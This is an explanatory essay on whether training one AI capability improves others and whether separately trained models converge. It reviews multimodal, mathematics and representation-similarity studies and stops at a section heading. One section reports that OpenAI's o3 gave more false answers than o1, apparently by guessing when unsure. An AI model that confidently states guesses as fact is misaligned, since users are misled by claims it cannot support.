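reward OR text OR video → reasoning AND memory AND perception AND …

If training one capability improved the others, developers would not have to train each one separately. The finished system would still have every capability, so general intelligence could still be defined as a conjunction.

Nobody has completed any of these routes, and leading language models already combine several. But all the routes assume that training one capability improves others, which researchers can test for particular pairs.

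### What text teaches a model about images

Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, ran more than 100 controlled experiments on language models pretrained only on text. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens (fragments of text), but the subject matter varied. The researchers then gave each model a ready-made image encoder and the same short training on captioned images and questions about pictures, so differences in visual skill came mainly from the pretraining text.

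Pretraining on code, mathematics, academic writing, or writing about art or food helped with tasks such as counting objects and solving visual IQ puzzles. Scores rose as the share of text involving reasoning increased, up to about 75%. Adding more than a small amount of text about how things look made little difference.

The effects were small. Across a range of mixtures, the average score on visual questions varied from 30.7% to 32.7%. In a larger test, two models with 7 billion parameters were each trained on a trillion tokens. The one trained on more reasoning text scored 38.6%, and the other scored 37.3%.

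Han and colleagues conclude that models learn to reason from text and then apply this reasoning to images. Their smaller experiments support this, since more reasoning text improved performance on reasoning-heavy visual tasks with each of three different image encoders. The larger test fits less well:

| Visual tests | Mainly require | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| General questions about images | Perception | 2.7 |
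| Reading text and charts | Perception | 2.1 |
| Science and mathematics with images | Reasoning | 0.7 |
| Spatial tasks, counting and puzzles | Reasoning | 0.3 |

If the benefit came from better reasoning, the last two gains should be the largest. They are small enough that they could be due to chance, because Han and colleagues used only one random seed.

Han and colleagues also asked models to explain their answers to visual questions, and had another language model judge the explanations. As the share of code-related reasoning text rose from 0% to 100%, the share of sound explanations rose from 4.5% to 9.5%. The explanations also became six times as long, which the researchers say may partly be a style learned from code.

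Perception depended more on the image encoder and on later training with images. When Han and colleagues removed perception examples from that training, scores fell most on general questions and on reading text and charts. Training on text seems to have taught the models some reasoning that they could reuse on images, but it could not replace training on images.

### When text and images compete

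Training on images could make a model worse at text, because the two may compete for the same connections. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Language Modeling* by training networks from scratch, so that no earlier language training could influence the results. One network was trained on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of video, captioned images or a mixture.

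The network that also trained on video predicted ordinary web text at least as well as the text-only network. The one that trained on captioned images did worst. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused this rather than the images, because captions are worded differently from most other text. On a second, less typical collection of text, all the networks that trained on more than text did slightly worse than the text-only one.

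Text, in turn, improved the networks' image generation when Tong and colleagues added it to a fixed amount of visual data. This may be partly because the tests required the networks to follow written descriptions.

Training on varied data also worked better than training only on data for the task being tested. Networks trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about images and 80 billion tokens of either text, captioned images or video did better on such questions than a network trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. A network was also better at predicting what a moving robot would see when it trained on half navigation data and half ordinary video than when it trained on navigation data alone. When the total amount of training was fixed, raising the share of navigation data above 1% helped little.

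Tong and colleagues infer that the networks acquired these abilities mainly from general training. This supports single-route arguments, although they infer that the networks still needed a little practice on the task itself to apply the abilities. Visual understanding also required captioned images, since video and plain text were not enough.

In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) trained 268 networks with 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters and found more competition. Text and images interfered with each other, and images interfered strongly with audio, but audio had almost no effect on text or images. These effects are unlikely to be due to chance, since repeating the smallest and largest runs with three random seeds changed the loss by less than 0.3%.

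The two studies handled images differently. Khandelwal and colleagues turned each image into tokens that the network predicted much like words. Their image data also came with captions, which Tong and colleagues had suspected of harming performance on text. Tong and colleagues used a ready-made encoder and gave text and images some separate layers. That separation alone lowered their measure of text errors from 15.9 to 15.1, so how much text and images compete depends partly on the model's design.

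It probably also depends on size. Khandelwal and colleagues model the loss on one kind of data as

loss = E + A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

where E is the loss that would remain however large the network and its training data became, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. The effective parameters are

N × e^(c × (1 − h))

where N is the actual number of parameters, h is the share of the training data that is of this kind, and c is negative if other data uses up capacity. For example, if c were −1 and half the data were of other kinds, the network would predict text as though it had only 61% of its parameters.

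In this formula, other kinds of data affect the second and third terms, which shrink as the network and its data grow, but they don't affect E. Competition would then do limited harm, and a large enough network could meet all the demands together. However, Khandelwal and colleagues assumed that E stays fixed and did not test that assumption separately. The formula did predict eight of nine losses in three new runs to within 2.6%.

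The ninth was a text model trained further on mostly images and audio. Its loss on text rose sharply and did not settle, so the order of training can matter as well as the mixture.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Mathematics is a popular subject for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 published models to test whether gains in mathematics carry over to other subjects. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked solutions.

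These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained two copies of the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics questions. One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Average score on four tests | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
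|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 28 | 50 | 54 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30 | 45 | 51 |
| Other tasks, such as following instructions | 46 | 21 | 53 |

(The paper prints 60 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.)

Both methods taught mathematics well, but fine-tuning badly damaged performance on the other tasks. The method may not explain the whole difference, because one copy learned from another model's writing and the other from its own.

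Much of the gain outside mathematics comes from one planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 65.4%. That increase makes up two-thirds of the total gain in other reasoning. Without that test, reinforcement learning raised the average from 37% to 46%, while fine-tuning raised it only to 38%. In the last group, a conversational question-answering test accounts for 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

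Such low starting scores may be partly due to the format of the answers. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which a model scored only 13% on a mathematics test, largely because it didn't put its answers in the expected form. Fine-tuning on a different task raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. At least part of the first increase came from learning the form, so anyone who compared only 13% with 65% would greatly overestimate how much mathematics the model had learned.

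Later studies support part of what Huan and colleagues found. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics harmed performance outside mathematics less than fine-tuning did, but that gains there were limited. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics maintained or slightly improved scores on general reasoning and coding.

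In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that whether training one capability helps or harms another can depend on the model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics data. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not improve all its other capabilities.

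Fine-tuning harmed Gemma on every task outside mathematics, but Qwen improved on some. The worked solutions used for training came from a larger Qwen model, so they were probably closer to what the smaller Qwen model would have written than to what Gemma would have. Part of the damage that Huan and colleagues attributed to fine-tuning may therefore come from a mismatch between the model being trained and the model that wrote the solutions.

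Some subjects also improve more easily than others when a model trains on something else. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on any one of four subjects raised a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by about 20 points. Its scores on logic problems and puzzles rose mainly when it trained on those same subjects. The training probably brought out mathematical ability that the model already had, since such different subjects all raised the mathematics score by a similar amount.

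*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) describes training in which a teacher model guided a smaller model's own attempts at questions. Training on coding or science questions improved the smaller model's mathematics, and changing the teacher had a larger effect than changing the subject of the questions. Training on code can therefore also pass on a teacher's mathematical ability.

### New ability or better use of an old one?

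A model that solves more problems after training may have learned a new method, or it may use a method it already had more often. One way to tell is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts and the trained model usually solves it on the first, training has made an existing ability more reliable.

Cheng and colleagues made this comparison and found that, on mathematics tests, the trained models typically solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. The models had become more reliable on many problems but much less likely, and perhaps unable, to solve some others.

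To explain this, Cheng and colleagues treat a solution as two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Suppose a model uses algebra on 50% of problems, systematic search on 30% and a diagram on 20%, and carries out each strategy perfectly. Training rewards algebra and search equally, and the model stops using diagrams. In their theory, it keeps the old ratio between the other two, so it now uses algebra 62.5% of the time and search 37.5%. Its success on new problems depends on which strategies work there:

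| Strategies that work | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra or search | 80% | 100% |
| Search or a diagram | 50% | 37.5% |
| Only a diagram | 20% | 0% |

The same training produces a gain, a loss and a complete failure, although the model has learned no new strategy. Two models could also react differently to the same data if they start with different preferences. Real models don't carry out every strategy perfectly, and training can also improve how well they do so.

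Cheng and colleagues compared 16 solutions per question from each version of Qwen. As predicted, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell, from 3.2 in the original model to 2.7 in the trained one. However, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 solutions to that question. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts (0.95¹⁶).

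The best evidence of broader ability comes from a task called BoxNet, where training raised the original Qwen model's first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Even these gains could come from making rare strategies more common. If the model uses a successful strategy once in 10,000 attempts, it has about a 10% chance of success within 1,024 attempts. If training makes it use that strategy once in 100 attempts, success is almost certain.

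### Better reasoning and more false answers

Reasoning and factual accuracy can move in different directions. In April 2025, OpenAI published test results for o3, a model that it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, o3 gave more right answers than its predecessor o1, but it also gave twice as many false ones:

| Model | Right | False | Neither |
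|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The last column assumes that both published rates are shares of all the questions. If so, o3 tried to answer 92% of them and o1 only 63%. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims, both right and wrong. OpenAI said it needed more research to find out why. The smaller model, o4-mini, did worse on both measures, which OpenAI attributes to its more limited world knowledge.

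o3's share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of false answers was 17 points higher. It may have recalled more facts than o1 and also guessed more. Its ability to recall facts may even have been the same, if o1 had declined to answer questions that it could have got right. o3 would score 12 points higher than o1 if only right answers counted, but o1 would score higher, by 31 to 26, if false answers were subtracted from right ones.

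This is much weaker evidence about cause than the training experiments, because OpenAI didn't train two models that differed only in their reasoning. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, a broader test of facts, where right answers rose from 47% to 49% and false ones from 44% to 51%. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of PersonQA, and he doubted that the result deserved so many headlines.

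GPT-5.5 set a record on Artificial Analysis's test of facts in 2026 but still trailed the best models on hallucination, which also suggests that recalling facts and declining to answer when unsure are separate capabilities. Training that rewards right answers and doesn't penalise false ones encourages guessing, and better reasoning won't necessarily change that.

### Why correlations don't predict transfer

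The positive correlations between models' test scores don't show that training on one capability improves the others. They come from comparing finished models that differ in size, data and training method all at once, so they can be strongly positive even if training on one capability makes another worse.

Suppose three laboratories have networks with capacities of 10, 20 and 30. Each trains two models, one that gives 40% of its capacity to text and the rest to images, and one that does the reverse:

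| Capacity | Text score | Image score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 30 | 12 | 18 |
| 30 | 18 | 12 |

Across the six models, text and image scores correlate at 0.56. But at any given capacity, gaining a point on text means losing a point on images. A researcher who saw only the correlation could easily conclude that training on text helps with images.

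The correlation between capabilities can depend heavily on which models are compared. Han and colleagues correlated scores on different kinds of visual test across 105 of their models, all with 3 billion parameters. The two groups of perception tests correlated at 0.37 and the two groups of reasoning tests at 0.33, but correlations between perception and reasoning were very weak or slightly negative. Ilić and Gignac had found an average correlation of 0.73 across language models of many sizes. The two studies used different tests, so size may not explain the whole gap, but models that differ mainly in their training text don't have to be good or bad at everything together.

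A correlation is also the same in both directions, so it can't predict both effects when two capabilities affect each other differently. Tong and colleagues found that text improved image generation, while images did little for text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that images harmed audio far more than audio harmed images.

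## Do systems that meet the same demands become alike?

Training on text can help a network with images, which suggests that text and images share some structure. If many other capabilities also share structure, laboratories that train networks to do everything might end up with similar networks, as the conjunctive argument predicts.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2024) call a version of this idea the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so the more alike any two successful systems are likely to be. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, apply the same reasoning to the number of tasks and call it the multitask scaling hypothesis. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that can do more tasks should have fewer possible representations.

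### Counting equations

Suppose a system has ten adjustable numbers. To do a task, it has to satisfy three equations, such as "the first number plus twice the fourth equals 7". If the equations are independent, each removes one direction in which the numbers can vary.

| Tasks | Equations | Free directions left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | Usually no exact solution |

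If systems must solve only one task, two laboratories could choose very different numbers and both succeed. With three tasks, every solution lies on a single line. A fourth task brings the total to 12 equations in ten unknowns, which usually can't all be true at once.

They can all be true if the tasks share structure. A system that reports a rectangle's area, perimeter and diagonal doesn't need to store three separate numbers, because it can calculate all three from the length and width. It could answer a fourth question about the rectangle without storing any more numbers.

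Having fewer solutions doesn't necessarily make them similar. If the solutions form a line, two of them can be any distance apart, because a line has no ends. The equation x² = 4 leaves no direction in which a solution can vary, but it still has two solutions, 2 and −2.

Solutions can also be harder to find when there are fewer of them. A combination lock with 10,000 settings is harder to guess if only one setting opens it than if a hundred do. When no exact solution exists, laboratories that prioritize different tasks will choose different compromises. Developers face the same problem when they merge specialist models.

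The number of free directions also depends on the size of the system. With 1,000 adjustable numbers, four tasks would leave 988 free directions, and large language models have billions of parameters. By this reasoning, larger models should have more ways to differ.

Huh and colleagues expect the opposite, for two reasons. Small models may be unable to reach the best solution and so end up with different approximations to it, while larger models can all reach it. They also think that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger models.

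The equations show how such a preference could work. Many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10, but only 5 and 5 have the smallest sum of squares. Choosing the smallest sum of squares always gives exactly one solution to linear equations that can be solved, however many free directions remain. Laboratories that followed this rule would all arrive at the same numbers because they trained their systems in the same way, even though the tasks themselves would allow other solutions.

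### Tasks that depend on the same hidden facts

Shared structure can make tasks compatible, and in some cases it also guarantees that every system that does the tasks perfectly contains the same information. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove a theorem of this kind in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*.

Suppose a system receives noisy readings of a ship's position and has to give the probability that the ship is north of one straight line on the map. If the probability is correct, the distance from the line to the system's best estimate can be worked out from it. An answer of 50% means the best estimate is on the line. If the remaining uncertainty is one kilometre (one standard deviation), an answer of 84% means the best estimate is one kilometre to the north.

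If the system also gives correct probabilities for a second line that crosses the first, the two distances fix a point on the map. Any system that answers both questions perfectly must therefore contain the best estimate of the ship's position, whatever its design. Two parallel lines wouldn't be enough, because they give the same coordinate twice. In general, determining the hidden variables takes at least as many questions as there are variables, and the questions must cover all the directions in which those variables can change.

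Unlike the fourth task in the table of equations, a hundred more questions about the ship would all be compatible with the first two. Extra questions can even help imperfect systems. If the errors in a system's answers are independent and average zero, Vafidis and colleagues expect the error in the position it encodes to halve when the number of questions quadruples.

The theorem assumes straight boundaries and some noise in the readings. Without noise, a perfect system would answer every question with 0% or 100%, which would reveal which side of a boundary the position is on but not how far away it is. For systems that turn their internal activity into probabilities with a standard S-shaped function, the theorem also implies that a weighted sum of the activity, plus a constant, gives approximately the best estimate of the position. If there are also many more questions than hidden variables,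 with boundaries in random directions, the system represents each variable along its own direction, at right angles to the others. Two systems could both represent the position in this way and still differ in everything else they contain.

### When matching outputs imply matching parts

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to prove the stronger claim that two networks solving the same hard task must also match internally, unit by unit.

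A typical network processes its input in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then applies a simple non-linear rule. One common rule keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Two layers from different networks match weakly if weighted sums of the unit activities in one, plus constants, reproduce the unit activities in the other. They match strongly if their units pair off one to one, with the activities in each pair differing only in scale. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks match weakly at two successive layers, then the units used for the task at the earlier layer must match strongly, even though weak matching seems much easier to achieve.

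Suppose two units in one network receive x and y, and two units in another receive x + y and x − y. The pairs match weakly, since each pair can be written as weighted sums of the other. Both networks then replace negative values with zero. The first network's outputs bend where x = 0 or y = 0, while the second's bend where x + y = 0 or x − y = 0. No weighted sum can move a bend from one line to another, so the networks no longer match. If two networks still match after this step, their units must have corresponded one to one before it.

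The theorem guarantees that a larger share of a layer's units will match when the task is harder. Yamins and Nayebi measure hardness by the smallest number of non-linear units, m, that a layer needs for a network of that design to solve the task. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m ÷ d of them must match. In a layer of 100 units, the guaranteed minimum is 70% if the task needs 70 units and 5% if it needs five.

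Yamins and Nayebi's other main theorem assumes only a weak match between the networks, at the final layer. It also requires the networks to be minimal, meaning roughly that no two units in a layer do the same job and no unit is superfluous. For minimal networks, a match at one layer implies a match at the layer before, and so on towards the input. They call this zippering.

Exceptions exist, but connection strengths chosen at random would have zero probability of producing one. Training doesn't choose strengths at random, but Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why it would favour the exceptions. They leave the question for future work.

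They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is "probably inevitable", but this conclusion depends heavily on the solutions being minimal and the tasks being hard enough.

Equal scores don't imply matching final layers. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time could make mistakes on entirely different questions and so disagree on 20% of them. Yamins and Nayebi have a version of the theorem for approximate matches, but errors can grow with each step back from the final layer. If errors can double at each layer, guaranteeing an equally close match ten layers earlier requires the final layers to match 1,024 times more closely. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated how fast errors grow in real network designs.

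Large networks may not be minimal either. They have far more connections than they seem to need, and developers can often remove some without much harm. Yamins and Nayebi reply that what matters is the share of a layer's units that the task requires, not the total number of connections. They also argue that the extra capacity must be useful, because language models keep getting better at predicting text as they get larger. This is a reasonable argument that the share isn't tiny, but nobody has measured it. Yamins and Nayebi suggest doing so by removing units or retraining networks with narrower layers.

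Some experiments support the general picture. Yamins and Nayebi report that when image classifiers started from different random connection strengths, their layers matched well before each non-linear step, diverged after it, and then matched again. They also cite an experiment with recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back to themselves. Harder tasks made these networks' activity patterns more alike but their connection strengths more different. Two laboratories could therefore build networks that work in much the same way but have very different connection strengths.

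The proofs are also new, and others will need to check them. Yamins and Nayebi found key steps of the zippering argument with help from ChatGPT, then checked the final proofs themselves.

### Are real models becoming more alike?

Laboratories don't all train their models on exactly the same task, so these theorems don't directly apply to those models. Huh and colleagues propose more broadly that networks trained on different data, and for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

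Colours are a simple example. Huh and colleagues made one map of colours from how often the words for them occur together in text, and another from how often the colours themselves occur together in photographs. Both maps roughly matched how people perceive colours, with similar colours close together.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared whole models using pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each image, it found the other images that a vision model represented most similarly (its nearest neighbours). It did the same for the captions with a language model, then calculated the average share of neighbours the two models had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models.

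However, the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that an average of 1.6 of each item's ten neighbours were the same in both models. In a set of 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would have about 0.1 in common by chance, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those able to do more visual tasks resembled one another more. This fits the multitask scaling hypothesis, but the resemblance could have other causes. They acknowledge that researchers tend to aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware. Models could therefore become more alike because their developers made similar choices.

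Some differences should remain even under Huh and colleagues' hypothesis. A picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. When they used more detailed captions, agreement between language and vision models rose. They also don't expect narrow systems to converge, since a program that predicts protein shapes may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

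### How size can imitate similarity

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can appear more similar to one another even if they have nothing in common.

The problem is worst for measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). To calculate it, researchers make a table for each model of how similar it represents every pair of items to be, then compare the tables on a scale from 0 to 1. In a layer with many units, unrelated items tend to look about equally different from one another, while each item still looks identical to itself. Two such tables will agree to some extent whatever the models have learned. For purely random activity in n items and d units per layer, the score is roughly

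d ÷ (d + n)

so two random layers with as many units as there are items would score about 0.5.

Deeper models also have more chances to match by luck, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belong to the right images, then repeating the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They repeat this many times and find the threshold that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

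(original score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

or zero if the original score is below the threshold. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.25 with a threshold of 0.12, and a large pair scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30. The large pair looks much more similar at first, but the corrected scores are 0.15 and 0.14.

In real models, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected scores no longer rose steadily with size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on shared neighbours, so their central result still holds. Gröger and colleagues describe their conclusion as a refinement of the hypothesis, in which models become increasingly alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between items.

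They took this to mean that convergence is local. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the comparison changed two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities.

Separating these differences requires a global measure that ignores exact distances. One such measure compares the models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, so a tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After the same correction for size, all 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance, and pairs with larger models generally scored higher.

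Agreement fell when You and colleagues also required the distances to match. Under one version of the rule, a shared link whose length differed by 10% between the models counted for 39% of a perfect match. The average score then fell to 39% of its original value for shared neighbours and to 35% for the tree. The stricter rule also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more. This is better evidence that distances aren't converging in the same way than the lower scores are, since any stricter rule would lower the scores.

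The tree is a less global measure than it sounds, though, because it always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. One link can do this for at most two items, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links are of this kind. This may partly explain why scores on the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.97. You et al. show convincingly that ignoring distances matters, but their evidence that models agree about the large-scale arrangement of the items is less convincing.

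### Similar to one another or true to the world?

Two models can agree and still be wrong. The models that learned to answer "cow" whenever a photograph contained grass could have very similar representations, because they would all have learned the same shortcut from similar photographs.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a more general version of this objection, using a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about the mind. Suppose a horse in bad light produces the same internal state as a dog. To say that the mind has made a mistake, we need a reason to think the state represents "a dog" rather than "a dog, or a horse in bad light". Correlations between states and objects can't supply that reason, because the state correlates with both dogs and horses in bad light.

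Measures of similarity between models have the same limitation. They can show that two models organise images in the same way, but not what either model represents them as. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of a network uses a representation and how that representation contributes to success or failure at a task. Until such studies are done, they argue, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures.

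That weaker claim would be enough for the conjunctive argument, which predicts that separate projects will build similar systems, not that those systems will be right about the world. But for the argument to hold, the systems must also be similar because they meet many demands. Comparing finished models can't establish that, because they differ in size and training data too. An experiment would have to vary the number of tasks and keep everything else the same.

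### Seven questions about 5,075 cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (not the Park who studied Countdown), did this in a very small world made up of the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. Each city had a random number for a name. Park gave the models only questions and answers, such as the distance between city 865 and city 4879, and never the cities' coordinates.

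Park trained small language models on one or more of seven tasks. The models all had the same design and saw the same total number of examples. Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways:

| Task | Question | Typical arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A curved sheet |
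| Triangle area | What area do three cities enclose? | Arcs |
| Perimeter | How long is the boundary of a shape? | A sheet |
| Compass | In which direction does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
| Inside | Is a city inside the shape that others form? | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Do the lines between two pairs of cities cross? | None, because the model failed to learn |

Every task except crossing led the models to encode the cities' coordinates, which Park could recover with a weighted sum of the units' activity. The models therefore had much the same information about the map but differed in how they arranged it. Even models trained on the same task sometimes arranged it differently if they started from different random connection strengths.

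Models trained on two tasks were much more alike than models trained on one. The average CKA between single-task models was as low as 0.48 for some pairs of tasks, but between two-task models it was above 0.84 for all the combinations compared, even when the models had no task in common. For example, a model trained on distance and triangle area resembled one trained on compass directions and perimeters. With three tasks, the average for models with no shared task stayed at about 0.85 in the later layers.

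The problems that Gröger and colleagues found should matter little here. Park compared the same layer in models of the same size, using 256 numbers for each of roughly 4,500 cities. Unrelated models would score only about 0.05 by the formula for random activity. The single-task models were also accurate at their own tasks (again except for crossing), so practising more than one task, rather than success alone, made models alike.

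This is good evidence for the multitask scaling hypothesis, but the setting strongly favored it. Every question was about the same two coordinates, so the tasks shared structure by design. A developer who requires a system to play chess, speak French and repair bicycles can't assume that those tasks share structure too. The models were also tiny and had the same architecture, so the experiment can't show that laboratories using different designs would build similar models.

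Adding a requirement can make a solution easier to find if learning to meet one requirement prepares the model for another. The model failed to learn the crossing task alone, but learned it when Park added any one of the other tasks. An extra requirement can't create new solutions, so it must have made an existing one easier to reach. Park suggests that the model learned where the cities were from the other task, and could then use their locations to work out which lines crossed.

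### Good answers from a divided map

Park then tested whether a model trained on all seven tasks could learn about new places. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the model further on questions about them. If the model used a single map for all seven tasks, learning the cities' locations through one task should have helped with the other six.

Training on some tasks helped the model with others. After training on angles, it improved on all the other kinds of question about Atlantis, but after training on distances, it could answer questions about distance and was little better at anything else.

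Distance training also interfered with other tasks. Models trained on distance and one other kind of question about Atlantis often did worse on a test than models trained only on whichever of the two kinds helped more. When Park tried to read the new cities' positions from these models, using the method that worked for the original cities, the errors were almost ten times as large as for models trained on pairs without distance. A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as anywhere else, so Atlantis itself did not cause the errors.

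The model seemed to use a single map when answering questions about familiar cities, but training on distances apparently stored new cities somewhere else. Of the tasks that models learned alone, distance had also produced the most unusual arrangement. Park stresses that this link is a correlation and doesn't know the mechanism.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) offers a possible explanation, arguing that good performance can hide disordered representations. Suppose a network has learned separately that Paris is north of Madrid, that Madrid is south of Paris, and that one flies north from Madrid to Paris. It would pass a geography test, but correcting a mistake about Madrid would mean changing it in several places. Two networks with the same score could differ greatly in how easily they can be corrected, and the difference might not show until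 somebody tried to teach them something new.

### Similar representations and similar abilities

Park's experiment also shows that similar representations and similar abilities don't always occur together. The model trained on distance and area had representations similar to those of the model trained on directions and perimeters, but neither had learned the other's tasks. Models trained on the same single task could be equally good at it while arranging the cities differently in their representations.

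Huh and colleagues suggest that larger models may hallucinate less as they converge on an accurate picture of reality, provided that their training data are varied and complete enough. But a model can represent facts accurately and still guess when it lacks the information to answer, as OpenAI's o3 may have done. Two laboratories could therefore build models that contain nearly the same information but differ in whether they make up an answer or indicate that they don't have one.

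Crows and apes both use tools and solve unfamiliar problems, although their last common ancestor lived more than 300 million years ago and probably did neither. Biologists call this separate evolution of similar traits convergent evolution. The outer part of an ape's brain is mostly layered, while much of the corresponding part of a crow's brain is made of clusters of cells, so similar abilities evolved in brains with quite different layouts. The two may still share ways of processing information, some of which they could have inherited from that ancestor. Most animal lineages never developed such abilities, so the example shows that there is more than one route to them, but not that evolution was bound to find one.

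Systems can also be alike because they fall short of the same demand. For example, if every laboratory freezes its models' connections after training, the models will all fall short in storing long-term memories. They will share this weakness because they share a design choice, regardless of what the list of demands requires.

The case for convergence is strongest for knowledge of the world. Images, captions and questions about distance can all depend on the same objects and places, so a system that handles many of them would likely benefit from representing those objects and places in a common way. The case is weaker for abilities such as remembering yesterday's conversation, noticing one's own mistakes or keeping a goal in mind. These are things a system does with information, and no single underlying structure would lead every laboratory to build them the same way.

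## Can separately trained capabilities be combined without loss?

The conjunctive argument assumes that one system can meet every demand at once. Developers now routinely test a version of this assumption. They further train several copies of a base model, each on one domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then try to combine these specialists into one network. The combination is lossless if the network matches every specialist in that specialist's domain.

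### Conflicting gradients and the Pareto front

Training changes a network's connections in small steps. At each step, the gradient for a domain is the direction of change that would reduce errors in that domain fastest. Two domains' gradients conflict if a small step that follows one would increase errors in the other domain.

Conflicting gradients don't always force a trade-off. Suppose a network has only two connections. The best step for mathematics changes them by 3 and 1, and the best step for writing changes them by −1 and 2. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. The result is negative, so the steps conflict, and a step for mathematics makes writing slightly worse. But their sum, which changes the connections by 2 and 3, improves both subjects, since the same calculation gives 9 with the mathematics step and 4 with the writing step.

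Conflicting gradients can cause an unnecessary loss if one subject has a much larger gradient. Suppose the step for mathematics were 30 and 10 instead of 3 and 1. Adding the writing step of −1 and 2 would give 29 and 12. The dot product of that sum with the writing step is −5, so the combined step would make writing worse. Older methods for training on several tasks reduced this problem by weighting the tasks, or by removing from each gradient the part that opposes another. Removing that part from the original mathematics step of 3 and 1 leaves 2.8 and 1.4, which still helps mathematics and does not harm writing.

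A model is on the Pareto front if no change can improve one of its capabilities without harming another. For example, a model with one adjustable number, x, might have an error of (x − 2)² in mathematics and (x − 6)² in writing. At x = 1, raising x improves both. Between 2 and 6, any change that improves one subject harms the other, so this range is the front. A developer can choose an error of 4 in each subject, or 0 in one and 16 in the other, but no value of x gives zero error in both. If each subject had its own adjustable number, both errors could reach zero, and the front would be a single point. Capabilities should therefore be easier to combine without loss in networks with more capacity.

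### Four ways to combine capabilities

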